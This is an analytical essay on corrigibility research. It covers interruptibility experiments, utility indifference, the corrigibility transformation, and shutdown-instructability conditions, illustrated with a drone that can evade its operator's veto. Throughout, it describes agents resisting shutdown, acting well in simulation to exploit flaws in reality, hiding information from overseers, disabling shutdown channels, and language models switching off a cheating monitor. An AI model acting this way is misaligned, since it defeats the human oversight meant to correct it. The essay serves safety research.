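Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in a small world with an imperfect supervisor. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. In either place, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits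 the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, and the agent loses 3 points.

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The averages below follow from the rewards.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
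| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Q-learning and the two versions of Sarsa started with the honest policy and abandoned it for one that earned less. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw even though the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa moved to the simulation, where nobody supervised it. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in the simulation so that it can exploit the flaw in reality.

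Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. This is a good argument if somebody is watching and can correct the reward. But disregarding an override doesn't give an agent the right goals. These agents attempted the forbidden act every time, and only the supervisor stopped them.

### The price of ignoring overrides

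Langlois and Everitt also ran the four algorithms on a slightly altered off-switch gridworld, plotting 15 training runs for each (an appendix gives the number as 10). Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ended up not pressing the button, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies pressed it. Virtual Sarsa was less stable than the theory suggests. Its tendency to press the button rose again near the end of training, and some runs switched back and forth. They think the instability was probably due to their fixed learning rate.

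The results reversed in a second gridworld, where the agent could drink whisky on its way to some gold. The whisky earned a small reward, but afterwards 90% of the agent's moves were random, mostly away from the gold. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, and the other two avoided it. Q-learning treats these random moves like any other override, so it values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. An agent that disregards interruptions for this reason will also disregard damage to its own motors.

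A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by recording the two kinds of override differently in training. If training records the action the agent chose, the random moves become part of how the environment responds, and a Q-learning agent learns to avoid the whisky. If it records the action the agent carried out, as Leike and colleagues did with Rainbow, Q-learning ignores the override. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which overrides are oversight and which are damage. This doesn't work for every override, because some, such as a supervisor testing the whole policy in simulation, can't be treated as part of the environment's response to a single action.

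### Policy gradients and language models

Developers mostly fine-tune language models with policy-gradient methods, which run the model, score the results and make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. The scores reflect any reward the model lost to interruptions. Suppose a monitor stops a model in half of its coding tasks, and a stopped task scores 0. Runs in which the model first switches off the monitor will score higher on average, so training will make switching it off more likely. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button in this way.

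Language models trained this way could plausibly learn to avoid interruptions, but none of these experiments tested a language model. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether there is an easy fix for methods that search directly for a policy. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, only on a one-step choice between options worth 1, 0 and −1. The override tended to select the options the agent was least likely to choose. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst option, so that the override would pick a better one, and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning always chose the best option and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the best two and earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the override nor exploited it. Langlois and Everitt left the study of its behaviour to future work.

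Language models provide some weak evidence. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. This result is consistent with the inference but could have other causes, and a model's questionnaire answers may not match its behavior.

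The inference applies only if interruptions happen during training and lower the score. Orseau and Armstrong warn that the obvious precaution, deleting every interrupted run from the training data, is also likely to introduce a bias. For example, if an operator stops only the runs that are going badly, deleting them makes a reckless policy look better than it is.

### Paying the agent for being stopped

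A designer can change the reward instead of the algorithm. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) lists what Soares and colleagues wanted from an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, and it should have no incentive to prevent people from pressing it or to make them press it.

Utility indifference, an idea of Armstrong's, tries to achieve this through compensation:

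reward if stopped = reward the agent would have expected if not stopped

In the example with one missile site, giving the drone 10 points for every veto it obeys raises the average for obedience from 5 points to 10. That is more than the 9 it would get by harming the operator, its highest-scoring way to escape the veto. Any compensation between 8 and 10 points makes obeying the best option. Above 10, the drone would score more by provoking vetoes, perhaps by choosing targets near villages.

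When the compensation is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that calculates the amount only when the agent reaches the point where a human can stop it. Suppose the agent expects 6 points from there but could earn 8 by a route that avoids that point. Compensation of 6 is too little, so the agent takes the other route. The paper suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

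The naive version also fails to make agents pass on their shutdown behaviour to agents they build. Suppose the drone could launch a helper to attack the site, and a helper without a radio receiver were slightly cheaper. The drone would choose the one without a receiver, because it gains nothing from a helper that obeys vetoes.

Causal indifference deals with this problem. As Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) presents it, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

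E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)]

H is the human's instruction, 1 for "carry on" and 0 for "shut down". R_N is the ordinary reward, and R_S is 0 if the system shuts down and −k if it doesn't. The symbol "do" means the calculation sets H directly, regardless of anything the agent did to influence it. Every policy therefore gets two scores, one for each instruction, and both count in full.

If k is 100, obeying earns the drone 10 points when the instruction is "carry on" and 0 when it is "shut down", for a total of 10. Destroying the tower earns 8 − 100 = −92, because the drone would then miss the instruction to shut down. Persuading the operator never to use the veto gains nothing, because the calculation includes a veto anyway. The drone also has a reason not to build a helper with no receiver, because doing so would lose it 100 points.

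Carey and Everitt prove that this method produces an agent that humans can safely shut down if k is large enough, an obedient policy exists and indifference is enough to keep the human vigilant. A vigilant human knows enough to ask for a shutdown when one is needed. The last condition is the most likely to fail. Since the calculation sets the instruction itself, the drone gains nothing by showing the operator the target. If pointing the camera at the target used even a little fuel, the drone would point it elsewhere.

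*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes another risk for agents that learn from human feedback. Such an agent can have an incentive to manipulate people into making dangerous changes that let it score higher.

### An agent unsure of its objective

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game, in which an agent aims to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. According to Hudson's summary, such an agent accepts shutdown because it learns from the request that shutting down is the best action.

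Suppose the drone's only aim is to do what its operator would want. It assigns a 60% probability to a strike being worth 10 to the operator and a 40% probability to it being worth −10. Firing without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the drone lets the operator decide, and the operator always knows whether the strike is good, it fires only when it should, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The veto is now useful to the drone, because destroying the tower would lower the expected value from 6 to 2.

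This depends on the operator making fewer mistakes than the drone. If p is the drone's confidence that the strike is good and e is the probability that the operator decides wrongly, deferring is worth 10·(p − e) and firing is worth 10·(2p − 1), so deferring is better only when e is less than 1 − p. If the operator is wrong 5% of the time, the drone should defer when it is 60% confident but ignore the operator when it is 99% confident. The design therefore gives the least protection when the drone is confident and mistaken.

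Hudson raises two other problems. First, the agent must already be trying to do what the human wants, and nobody knows how to ensure that. Second, later work by Garber and colleagues shows that the agent may no longer accept shutdown when information is incomplete.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's corrigibility transformation works for almost any goal, as it did for the drone earlier. Once the agent can refuse shutdown requests and other changes to its goal without effort, the trainers replace its reward with

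R_C = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts requests

R_C = Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses them

where Q(s, a, refuse) is the return the agent could expect under its original goal if it took action a and refused, and δ is a small bonus. The discount factor becomes zero, so the agent cares only about the reward for its current choice. It receives that reward before the action takes effect, so it can't increase the reward by tampering with its goal afterwards. Hudson proves that the new goal leads to the same actions as the old one, apart from accepting requests, and that it costs no performance before the first request arrives.

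The detailed results of Hudson's first gridworld experiment also show whether banning agents from refusing shutdown leads them to block the request instead, which the overall success rates did not show. The agent could press a button to disable the authorised shutdown channel, which otherwise sent a request 90% of the time when the agent crossed its tile. Each method had 64 training runs.

| Method and layout | Pressed the button | Accepted shutdown |
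|---|---|---|
| Can't refuse, both channels active | 63% | 0% |
| Can't refuse, only authorised channel active | 80% | 2% |
| Transformed goal, both channels active | 3% | 89% |
| Transformed goal, only authorised channel active | 0% | 92% |

When agents could refuse and had the ordinary reward, they pressed the button in at most 11% of runs, so the ban made pressing it far more common. This is direct evidence of agents substituting another act that defeats oversight, though only in a tiny environment. Before training, all the agents had also learned from demonstrations that included trips to the buttons, so they didn't have to discover the button for themselves.

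In the second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking a supervised piece of unripe fruit usually triggered a request to change their policy. Ordinary agents picked about 8 supervised pieces per run and refused nearly every request. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervision, picking 0.3 supervised pieces per run, but they also collected one-third fewer pieces of ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal accepted at least 95% of requests, whether fruit was plentiful or scarce.

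Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using prompts instead of training. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning and blocked their code if it detected cheating. When the prompt mentioned a way to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, this fell to 1%. However, that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so any model that follows instructions would have improved. The models still cheated in 92% of cases, since the transformation is meant to change only how a model responds to oversight.

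Successors are also a problem for this design. Hudson extends it to penalise any action that creates an agent without the same property, and proves that no such action is then worthwhile. But the proof assumes that the designer knows which actions those are. Hudson leaves a full definition to others and suggests, as a short-term approximation, penalising actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists correction. The designer therefore has to list forbidden acts again, though only those that create new agents.

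### When is it in the agent's interest to ask?

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an agent that chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask a human, while the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can correct the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees in the same step.

The paper proves that if the agent benefits more from acting alone than from asking, acting alone can't make the human worse off, provided two conditions hold. First, a single shared quantity must track how each player's reward changes when that player changes policy. Second, the human must get no separate benefit from the agent asking. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, which makes the guarantee trivial.

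In their gridworld, this shared reward deducts 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for overseeing. If oversight always prevents the unsafe action, asking and overseeing together are worthwhile when the chance of such an action is above 0.4%. But doing either without the other only loses 0.1 points, so the agent could settle into never asking and the human into never overseeing.

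That didn't happen in the gridworld, where violations fell from about 15% to zero as the players learned to ask and oversee near danger. Overman and Bayati also report fewer safety violations after using policy gradients to fine-tune two 30-billion-parameter language models on simulated office and household tasks, with one model playing the human. The design still requires someone to specify which actions are unsafe, and an agent has no reason to ask about a danger that the specification leaves out.

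Constraints and indifference give the drone different incentives. Under a constraint, the drone would still earn 4 points more by harming the operator than by obeying. With full compensation for vetoes, it would lose a point by harming the operator, even if no constraint covered that act. Compensation spares the designer from having to list every harmful act, but it requires a good estimate of what the drone would have earned without the veto, and the drone needs some other reason to keep the operator informed.

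## Can a constraint name the loss of oversight itself?

Each rule so far has protected one part of the channel, such as the operator, the tower or the radio link, so the drone could look for a part that no rule covers. A designer could instead constrain the result that interfering with any of these parts has in common, which is that humans can no longer stop the drone when they should. Carey and Everitt give formulas for this loss of control in *Human Control*, which also contains the proof about causal indifference.

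Carey and Everitt's model covers a single decision about shutdown. The agent first makes some early choices, such as where to fly and what to show the operator. The human then gives the instruction H, again 1 for "carry on" and 0 for "shut down". The agent responds, and S is 0 if the agent and any other agents it created have shut down. U is the value of the outcome to the human, with 0 as a neutral level. Their own example is a chatbot that earns reward for keeping people talking. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after the user does.

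### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Write U_(S=0) for the value of the outcome if the agent shuts down, and K for everything the human knows when giving the instruction. The three conditions are:

Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Vigilance: if E[U | K] < E[U_(S=0) | K], then H = 0

Caution: E[U_(S=0)] ≥ 0

Obedience means that the agent would certainly shut down if the human told it to. Because of the "do", this also covers orders that the human never actually gives. Vigilance means that the human orders a shutdown whenever, on the available information, carrying on would be worse than stopping. This describes the human's behaviour, but the agent has to make sure of it. Caution means that shutting the agent down leaves the human no worse off than neutral, on average. Carey and Everitt call a policy that meets all three conditions "shutdown instructable", and their algorithm looks for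 the best one:

maximise E[R] subject to obedience, caution and P(the human is vigilant) = 1

R can be any reward, including the drone's points. The problem resembles a CMDP with very strict limits, except that obedience depends on what would have happened if the human had given a different order, while a CMDP's costs depend on what actually happens in a run.

A designer could estimate obedience with drills, in which the operator sends a stop order on a random 5% of missions, whatever the target. The share of those orders that stop the drone estimates the probability in the formula. However, if the drone destroys the tower on only one mission in 1,000, a drill will catch it about once in 20,000 missions. The drills must also be unpredictable, because a drone that recognised them could pass them by keeping the tower intact only on those missions.

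### Testing the conditions on the drone

Suppose half of all strikes are worth 10 to the humans, and the other half are worth −20, perhaps because they are near a village. An operator who can see the target vetoes the harmful ones.

| What the drone does | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | Met | Met | Met |
| Destroys the tower | Broken | Met | Met, if the tower has little other value |
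| Ignores its receiver | Broken | Met | Met |
| Harms the operator | Met | Broken | Broken |
| Makes itself indispensable | Met | Met | Broken |

After the drone destroys the tower, the operator still orders it to stop when necessary, but the orders have no effect. Obedience therefore fails even on missions where the operator would have approved the strike. A cost that counted only disobeyed orders would be zero on those missions.

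If the drone harms the operator but leaves its own radio working, a stop order would still stop the drone. Vigilance fails because the camera image still reaches the console, but nobody is there to react if it shows a village. Caution fails too, because shutting the drone down afterwards doesn't undo the injury.

The drone could also make itself indispensable, for instance by becoming the only thing that protects a field hospital. Suppose shutting it down would now be worth −50 to the humans. An alert operator who sees it about to make a bad strike, worth −20, will rightly let it continue. Carey and Everitt added caution to rule this out.

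The three conditions are a real improvement on the earlier rules. None of them refers to towers, receivers or operators, so the designer doesn't need to list forbidden acts.

Hiding the target, which earned the drone 6 points, is a harder case. An operator who sees nothing knows only that the average strike is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so a vigilant operator refuses every strike and the drone gains nothing by hiding. But if a bad strike were worth −6, the average would be +2, and letting the drone fire would be better than stopping it. The operator would then count as vigilant without vetoing anything. The drone would also meet the other two conditions, and the algorithm would select hiding over obeying, which earns only 5 points. The humans would get 2 on average instead of the 5 they would get if the operator could see.

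Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't withhold information to avoid shutdown. Their formula seems to support this only if an uninformed human would do better to stop the agent. They accept that the agent could still manipulate people in other ways if it does enough good at the same time. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

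Caution also constrains an average, so it allows exceptions, as a budget does. If shutting the drone down would leave the humans 2 points ahead on 98% of missions, the drone could make shutdown leave them 50 points behind on the other 2% and still satisfy the formula.

### What the guarantee rests on

Carey and Everitt prove that their algorithm always produces a shutdown-instructable policy, provided one exists. The proof is immediate, as they note, because the algorithm considers only policies that meet the three conditions defining shutdown instructability. It gives no method for checking the conditions or finding such a policy.

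The proof that these policies benefit the human is more informative. Whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping, a vigilant human orders a stop and an obedient agent stops. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The average outcome is therefore at least as good as that of shutting the agent down every time, which is zero or above because the agent is cautious.

An agent could also try to work out for itself when to shut down. In one version of the chatbot example, the chatbot manipulates the user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It shuts down whenever it should, so the user benefits. But if the user wanted only obedience, the same policy would score −1, while shutting down would score 0. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together protect the human against such changes of mind, as long as the human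 remains vigilant afterward.

The algorithm's main weakness is that vigilance and caution both contain U, the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt themselves point out that a designer who knew U could build an agent that maximised it, and would have much less need for instructions. Corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown without trying to prevent or manipulate them, is meant to protect people when the designer is wrong about what they want.

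A mistake in U would carry over into the constraint. Suppose the designer's estimate for a strike near a village is +10, when the correct value is −20. An operator who has stopped paying attention and never vetoes such strikes would count as vigilant. The drone would have no reason to keep the operator alert, and the measured violation would be zero.

The definition of obedience doesn't contain U, so a designer could impose obedience directly and approximate vigilance and caution. For vigilance, Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, training the agent to describe the consequences of its plans, and using interpretability tools to detect lies. For caution, they suggest penalising large or irreversible effects. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because the guarantee requires vigilance with probability one.

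### When has a system shut down?

Even a rule that an agent must obey shutdown commands needs a definition of shutdown. A simple machine can just be unplugged. But Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has delegated its work to other agents could achieve nothing. Ideally, they say, the system would stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user.

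Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, treat shutdown as a set of states that the agent can't leave. The designer can choose which states qualify and could exclude any in which the agent has created remote subagents, though Gunter et al. concede that counting subagents may be difficult in practice. If the drone had launched a helper before the operator told it to stop, a cost based only on the drone's own motors would be zero while the helper flew on to the target.

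They also describe "playing dead", where an agent enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but can leave it. The drone might land, cut its motors and take off again ten minutes later. Their main result concerns agents that earn close to the highest possible reward. They prove that if all such agents shut down quickly in one environment, those in a sufficiently similar environment will take at most one step longer on average, provided they don't play dead. Without that condition, even a tiny change to the environment can produce an agent that never shuts down. Their definition of safety is weaker than obedience, because it allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while as long as it shuts down later.

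### Five rewards in order of priority

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) objects that Carey and Everitt's approach requires an explicit measure of human utility, and proposes five reward terms meant to make an agent corrigible without one. Overman and Bayati describe this proposal as an alternative to the off-switch game, because the agent doesn't have to be unsure of its objective.

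Nayebi starts with a proof that an ordinary reward can't do the job. Besides accepting shutdown and neither preventing nor provoking it, as Soares and colleagues wanted, the agent must create only agents that also accept shutdown, and must otherwise pursue its normal goal. The proof considers environments with three features:

- Shutting down earns zero reward forever.
- The agent can rewrite its reward so that it receives a fixed amount at every later step, more than twice the largest genuine reward.
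- Some states are catastrophic for humans but still earn the agent a positive reward.

An agent that maximises its total reward will refuse to shut down whenever continuing would earn it more than zero. It will rewrite its reward whenever it can, and it will cause a catastrophe if that is the only way to get a very valuable resource. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can meet all five criteria in every environment of this kind.

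This is weaker than it sounds, because the result depends heavily on the environment. Compensation for shutdown, for instance, would remove the reason to refuse it, but the proof fixes the reward for shutdown at zero. Nayebi's own agent also maximises a single number, a weighted sum of the five terms:

U_A = α₁·U₁ + α₂·U₂ + α₃·U₃ + α₄·U₄ + α₅·U₅

| Term | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 10 |
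| U₂, switch access | 0, minus any change in the probability that the off switch would work | 8 |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| U₄, low impact | 0, minus the average change in a chosen set of other measures | 5 |
| U₅, task | Between −B and B | 1 |

Nayebi calls the order lexicographic, meaning that no gain on a lower term can make up for a loss on a higher one. The weights have to be far enough apart to enforce this:

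α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + B·α₅

α₄ > (2B / |c_min|)·α₅

Here c_min is the score for the mildest possible breach of the low-impact term. With B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, the example weights pass all three tests, since 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5 and 5 > 4.

If an agent acts without approval instead of waiting, its deference score falls from +1 to −1, which loses it 20 points. The most it could gain is 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task, or 19 in all. Waiting is therefore always better, by at least 1 point. The 20-point loss is a fixed penalty, like the drone's penalty of 20 for killing its operator. The drone's penalty failed when the mission grew to forty sites, but here B caps how many points the task can add.

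The weight for switch access appears in none of the three conditions because the agent in this game can only wait for approval, switch itself off, or disable the off switch and act. The proof relies on the fact that waiting never disables the switch. A real drone could ask for approval and jam the reply, and the designer would need the switch-access term to detect that.

In the proof, the agent also chooses what to tell the human, sending whichever true, low-impact message leads to the best expected task score given how the human will respond. A drone could therefore report truthfully that it has found a missile site and leave out the village. In the workshop version of the paper, published in February 2026, Nayebi adds a low-impact measure of whether anyone could press the off switch. By its formula, this measure wouldn't catch a selective report, because the operator could still press the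 switch, but would be less likely to. The same version adds a penalty for changing the agent's own values.

### How much error can the guarantee tolerate?

Nayebi allows the agent to learn the five terms imperfectly. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned total, and ε_control the amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy. A failure means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or breaking the low-impact term. Its probability is at most

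(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)·(ε_control + 4·ε_model)

where each Δ is a safety margin. In the example:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2B·α₅ = 20 − 12 − 5 − 2 = 1

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2B·α₅ = 12 − 5 − 2 = 5

Δ₃ = |c_min|·α₄ − 2B·α₅ = 2.5 − 2 = 0.5

The bound is therefore 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2 times the combined error. If the combined error is 0.01, the agent fails at most 3.2% of the time.

Getting the error that low would be difficult. Suppose the agent follows the best policy for the true terms, so ε_control is zero, and each learned term is accurate to within 0.001. The weights add up to 30, so the error in the total could be 0.03, and the bound is 3.2 × 4 × 0.03, or about 38%. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't help, because the errors would grow tenfold too. Lowering the task's weight from 1 to 0.1 widens the margins and brings the bound down to about 11%.

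The learned terms must also be accurate for every possible history. Nayebi's abstract describes the error as a mean squared error, but the theorems limit the maximum error. A small average error would not be enough, since an agent could seek out the rare situations where the learned terms are badly wrong.

Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent need not benefit anyone. If acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the overseer always says yes, an agent that waits for approval produces −2 every time. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the overseer is vigilant, whereas Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure this. Under Nayebi's scheme, a drone that sent so many requests that its operator approved them unread would still score +1 for deference each time.

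### From one decision to many

For longer runs, Nayebi adds up the five terms over time with a discount factor γ, and assumes that any agent the original one creates inherits the same terms. Each margin must then be larger than

2·(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + B·α₅)·γ/(1 − γ)

This is the most that one choice could change the agent's later rewards. The condition is necessary for the proof because the safety terms are rewards too. If the drone earns 10 points for deference in every round and none after a permanent shutdown, then with γ = 0.99 it could lose up to 990 points of future deference rewards by being shut down. It would lose only 20 points by acting without approval to prevent the shutdown.

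In the example, the weights add up to 30 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so γ must be below about 0.008. The guarantee then covers only an agent that values the next round at less than 1% of the current one. Other weights don't help much. Nayebi's appendix gives a limit of 0.2 when c_min is −0.5, but that figure comes from raising the low-impact weight without accounting for the three weights that must stay above it. If those rise too, no choice of weights allows γ to exceed 0.05.

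For larger values of γ, the appendix suggests clipping rewards. Clipping the task reward would make little difference here, because the four safety terms account for 29 of the 30 points.

The bound also weakens quickly as runs get longer because it grows exponentially with the number of rounds, even though Nayebi is right that the failure probability rises only linearly with the error. With the example weights and γ = 0.005, the bound gives no guarantee for a run of three rounds unless the combined error is below about four millionths.

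The theorem also covers a "control meter", which rises from 0 towards 1 according to the risk the designer assigns to each action. Nayebi proves that if the agent commits no failure, the probability of a complete loss of control stays below 1. Over 100 rounds, the formula gives an upper bound of 99.5%.

A commenter on Nayebi's own summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, doubts that strict priorities can work unless the agent looks only a short way ahead, because otherwise any slight uncertainty about the highest priority would dominate its decisions. Nayebi replies that the four safety terms are one-step tests and that only the task involves long-term planning. That would be a better design, and it resembles Hudson's method of setting the discount factor to zero. But the theorem adds up the safety terms over time, so it doesn't describe such an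 agent. As the commenter says, somebody would still have to build an AI that is suitably short-sighted about safety.

Nayebi also considers an agent that has lost the five terms because somebody hacked it. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. In the proof, an agent runs some other program and misbehaves only if that program finishes. A perfect checker could then tell whether any program will finish, which is impossible. A designer may still be able to prove that one particular agent is safe, and the result gives little information about how often practical tests would fail.

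Nayebi argues that a checker can efficiently test an agent's safety over a fixed number of steps by simulating the agent. But the test in the proof passes an agent if its measured rate of violations is below a quarter, so it would usually pass an agent that disabled its off switch in one run out of ten. The test also requires a simulator that includes the humans.

Neither Carey and Everitt nor Nayebi reports an experiment, and there appears to be no published test of either method. In the summary, Nayebi calls it an open question whether current models can achieve acceptable failure rates. A first test of Carey and Everitt's algorithm could be a small gridworld experiment, in which the researcher decides what the simulated human wants and can calculate all three conditions exactly. The researcher could introduce errors into U and measure how soon the agent starts to interfere with oversight.

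### Protecting people without protecting their veto

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that protecting human welfare, for example by constraining harm to people, doesn't protect the human veto. An AI whose goal is human welfare can't achieve it by killing everyone, but it can still gain by making humans less likely to overrule it. This need not hurt anybody, as when the drone hides its target from the operator.

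Clark also argues that counting the loss of autonomy as a harm may not be enough to deter manipulation, because so few people hold the veto. Suppose 1,000 people can stop a system that serves 8 billion, and its goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare. Manipulating those 1,000 lowers total welfare by at most their entire share, or one eight-millionth. If escaping their veto would raise the total by 1%, the system gains by manipulating them. To deter it, at least 1% of the population, or 80 million people, would have to hold the veto.

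Clark lists several exceptions to the argument. It fails if the AI expects its overseers to catch mistakes it would otherwise make, since their veto is then useful to it. It fails if everyone loses welfare when an AI captures its overseers, as on theories that count living under unaccountable power as a harm in itself. It also fails if the designer forbids manipulation outright instead of weighing it against other harms. And if humans rarely overrule the AI, it has little to gain from circumventing their oversight.

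People can also stop using a veto for good reasons. Clark distinguishes trust, where overseers see the AI clearly and decide they don't need to intervene, from capture, where the AI has degraded their information or options. An overseer can't distinguish the two by the AI's compliance alone. Clark links trust to Carey and Everitt's vigilance, since a vigilant human would still ask for a shutdown when one was needed. But vigilance concerns only whether the human's choice is good for the human given the available information. The operator who let the drone fire blind, because the average strike was worth +2, counted as vigilant despite having lost the veto in practice. Of the three conditions, only obedience protects the veto itself, and only when somebody uses it.

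### Is shutdown the right problem?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether designers need guarantees this strong. He argues that preventing existential catastrophe requires an agent to accept shutdown only when its actions would otherwise lead to one, not during harmless tasks. He finds that the main arguments for expecting resistance in catastrophic cases depend on assumptions that their proponents haven't adequately defended.

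One such argument is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would ruin most of them. He replies similarly to a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects a better outcome if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad objects that an urgent request to stop should change what the agent expects, as it does in the off-switch game. He adds that an agent that cares about human preferences would dislike ignoring the request.

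Thorstad also criticises a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in unfamiliar situations. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that produces the best behaviour in training. On that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no more likely to leave an albino snake alone than to take it, but real models generalise better than that. Thorstad accepts that some language models have avoided shutdown in experiments, but notes that the most thorough study involved harmless mathematics problems, and that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in a follow-up with three leading models.

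These are good objections to treating resistance as inevitable, but they are less reassuring about an agent trained to maximise a reward that leaves out what people want. A stop order gives the drone new information about the target, but the drone earns the same points whether or not the target was a village. Thorstad's narrower problem also excludes most of what the drone's operator does. An agent could stop for every emergency and still avoid routine vetoes, and a bad strike on one village isn't an existential catastrophe.

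Thorstad also complains that making agents less likely to resist shutdown can lower their performance. He describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which removes one reason to resist. In his example, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to extend it to five and collect more coins. An agent with no preference about length takes the short run half the time, however many coins the longer one offers. If the short run is worth 1 coin and the long one 100, the agent averages about 50 instead of the 100 it could collect. Hudson similarly says that earlier work had produced no goals that were both corrigible and competitive.

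The proposals in this section could also be burdensome. An agent that follows Nayebi's best policy asks for approval before every action, even trivial ones. A cautious approach would rule out a system that people come to depend on, such as one that runs a power grid, unless its owners kept a working backup to use when they switched it off.

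## Do general penalties on side effects cover acts nobody listed?

Carey and Everitt's three conditions don't list forbidden acts, but two of them require the designer to know what humans value. A general side-effect penalty is meant to require neither a list nor that knowledge. It penalizes the agent for any change to the world, so that the agent makes only the changes its task requires. A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room then doesn't have to mention the vase in its path.

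Most such penalties have the same form:

reward in training = task reward − β·d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state the designer compares the world with, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that makes an omelette. The reward for the omelette has to outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, because the agent can't avoid breaking them. The few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase should not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

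### Reachable states and attainable goals

Krakovna and colleagues measure change by what the agent can still do. Suppose the effects of actions are certain. R(x; y) is then γ^n if the agent needs at least n steps to get from state x to state y, and 0 if it can't get there at all. Their measure, relative reachability, is

d = (1/N)·Σ_y max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

where N is the number of states. Ignoring discounting, if a robot pushes a box into a corner and puts 30 of 100 states out of reach, d is 0.3. If it pushes the box sideways and loses only 5 states, d is 0.05. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the robot can return to the baseline, is 1 in both cases if neither push is fully reversible, so it gives the robot no reason to choose the gentler one.

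Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the reward as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ·Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, nothing)

Each i is an auxiliary goal, and Q_i(s, a) is the return the agent could expect if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Here λ is a fixed weight, not a multiplier that an algorithm adjusts. The auxiliary goals can be random, because an act like spilling paint in a factory makes many goals harder to achieve and so probably also interferes with what the designer really wanted. In one small test, five random goals were enough to stop an agent from wedging a box in a corner.

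Relative reachability penalizes only losses in what an agent can achieve, while AUP also penalizes gains. Such gains are normally unobjectionable, but an agent can also become more able to achieve things by escaping shutdown.

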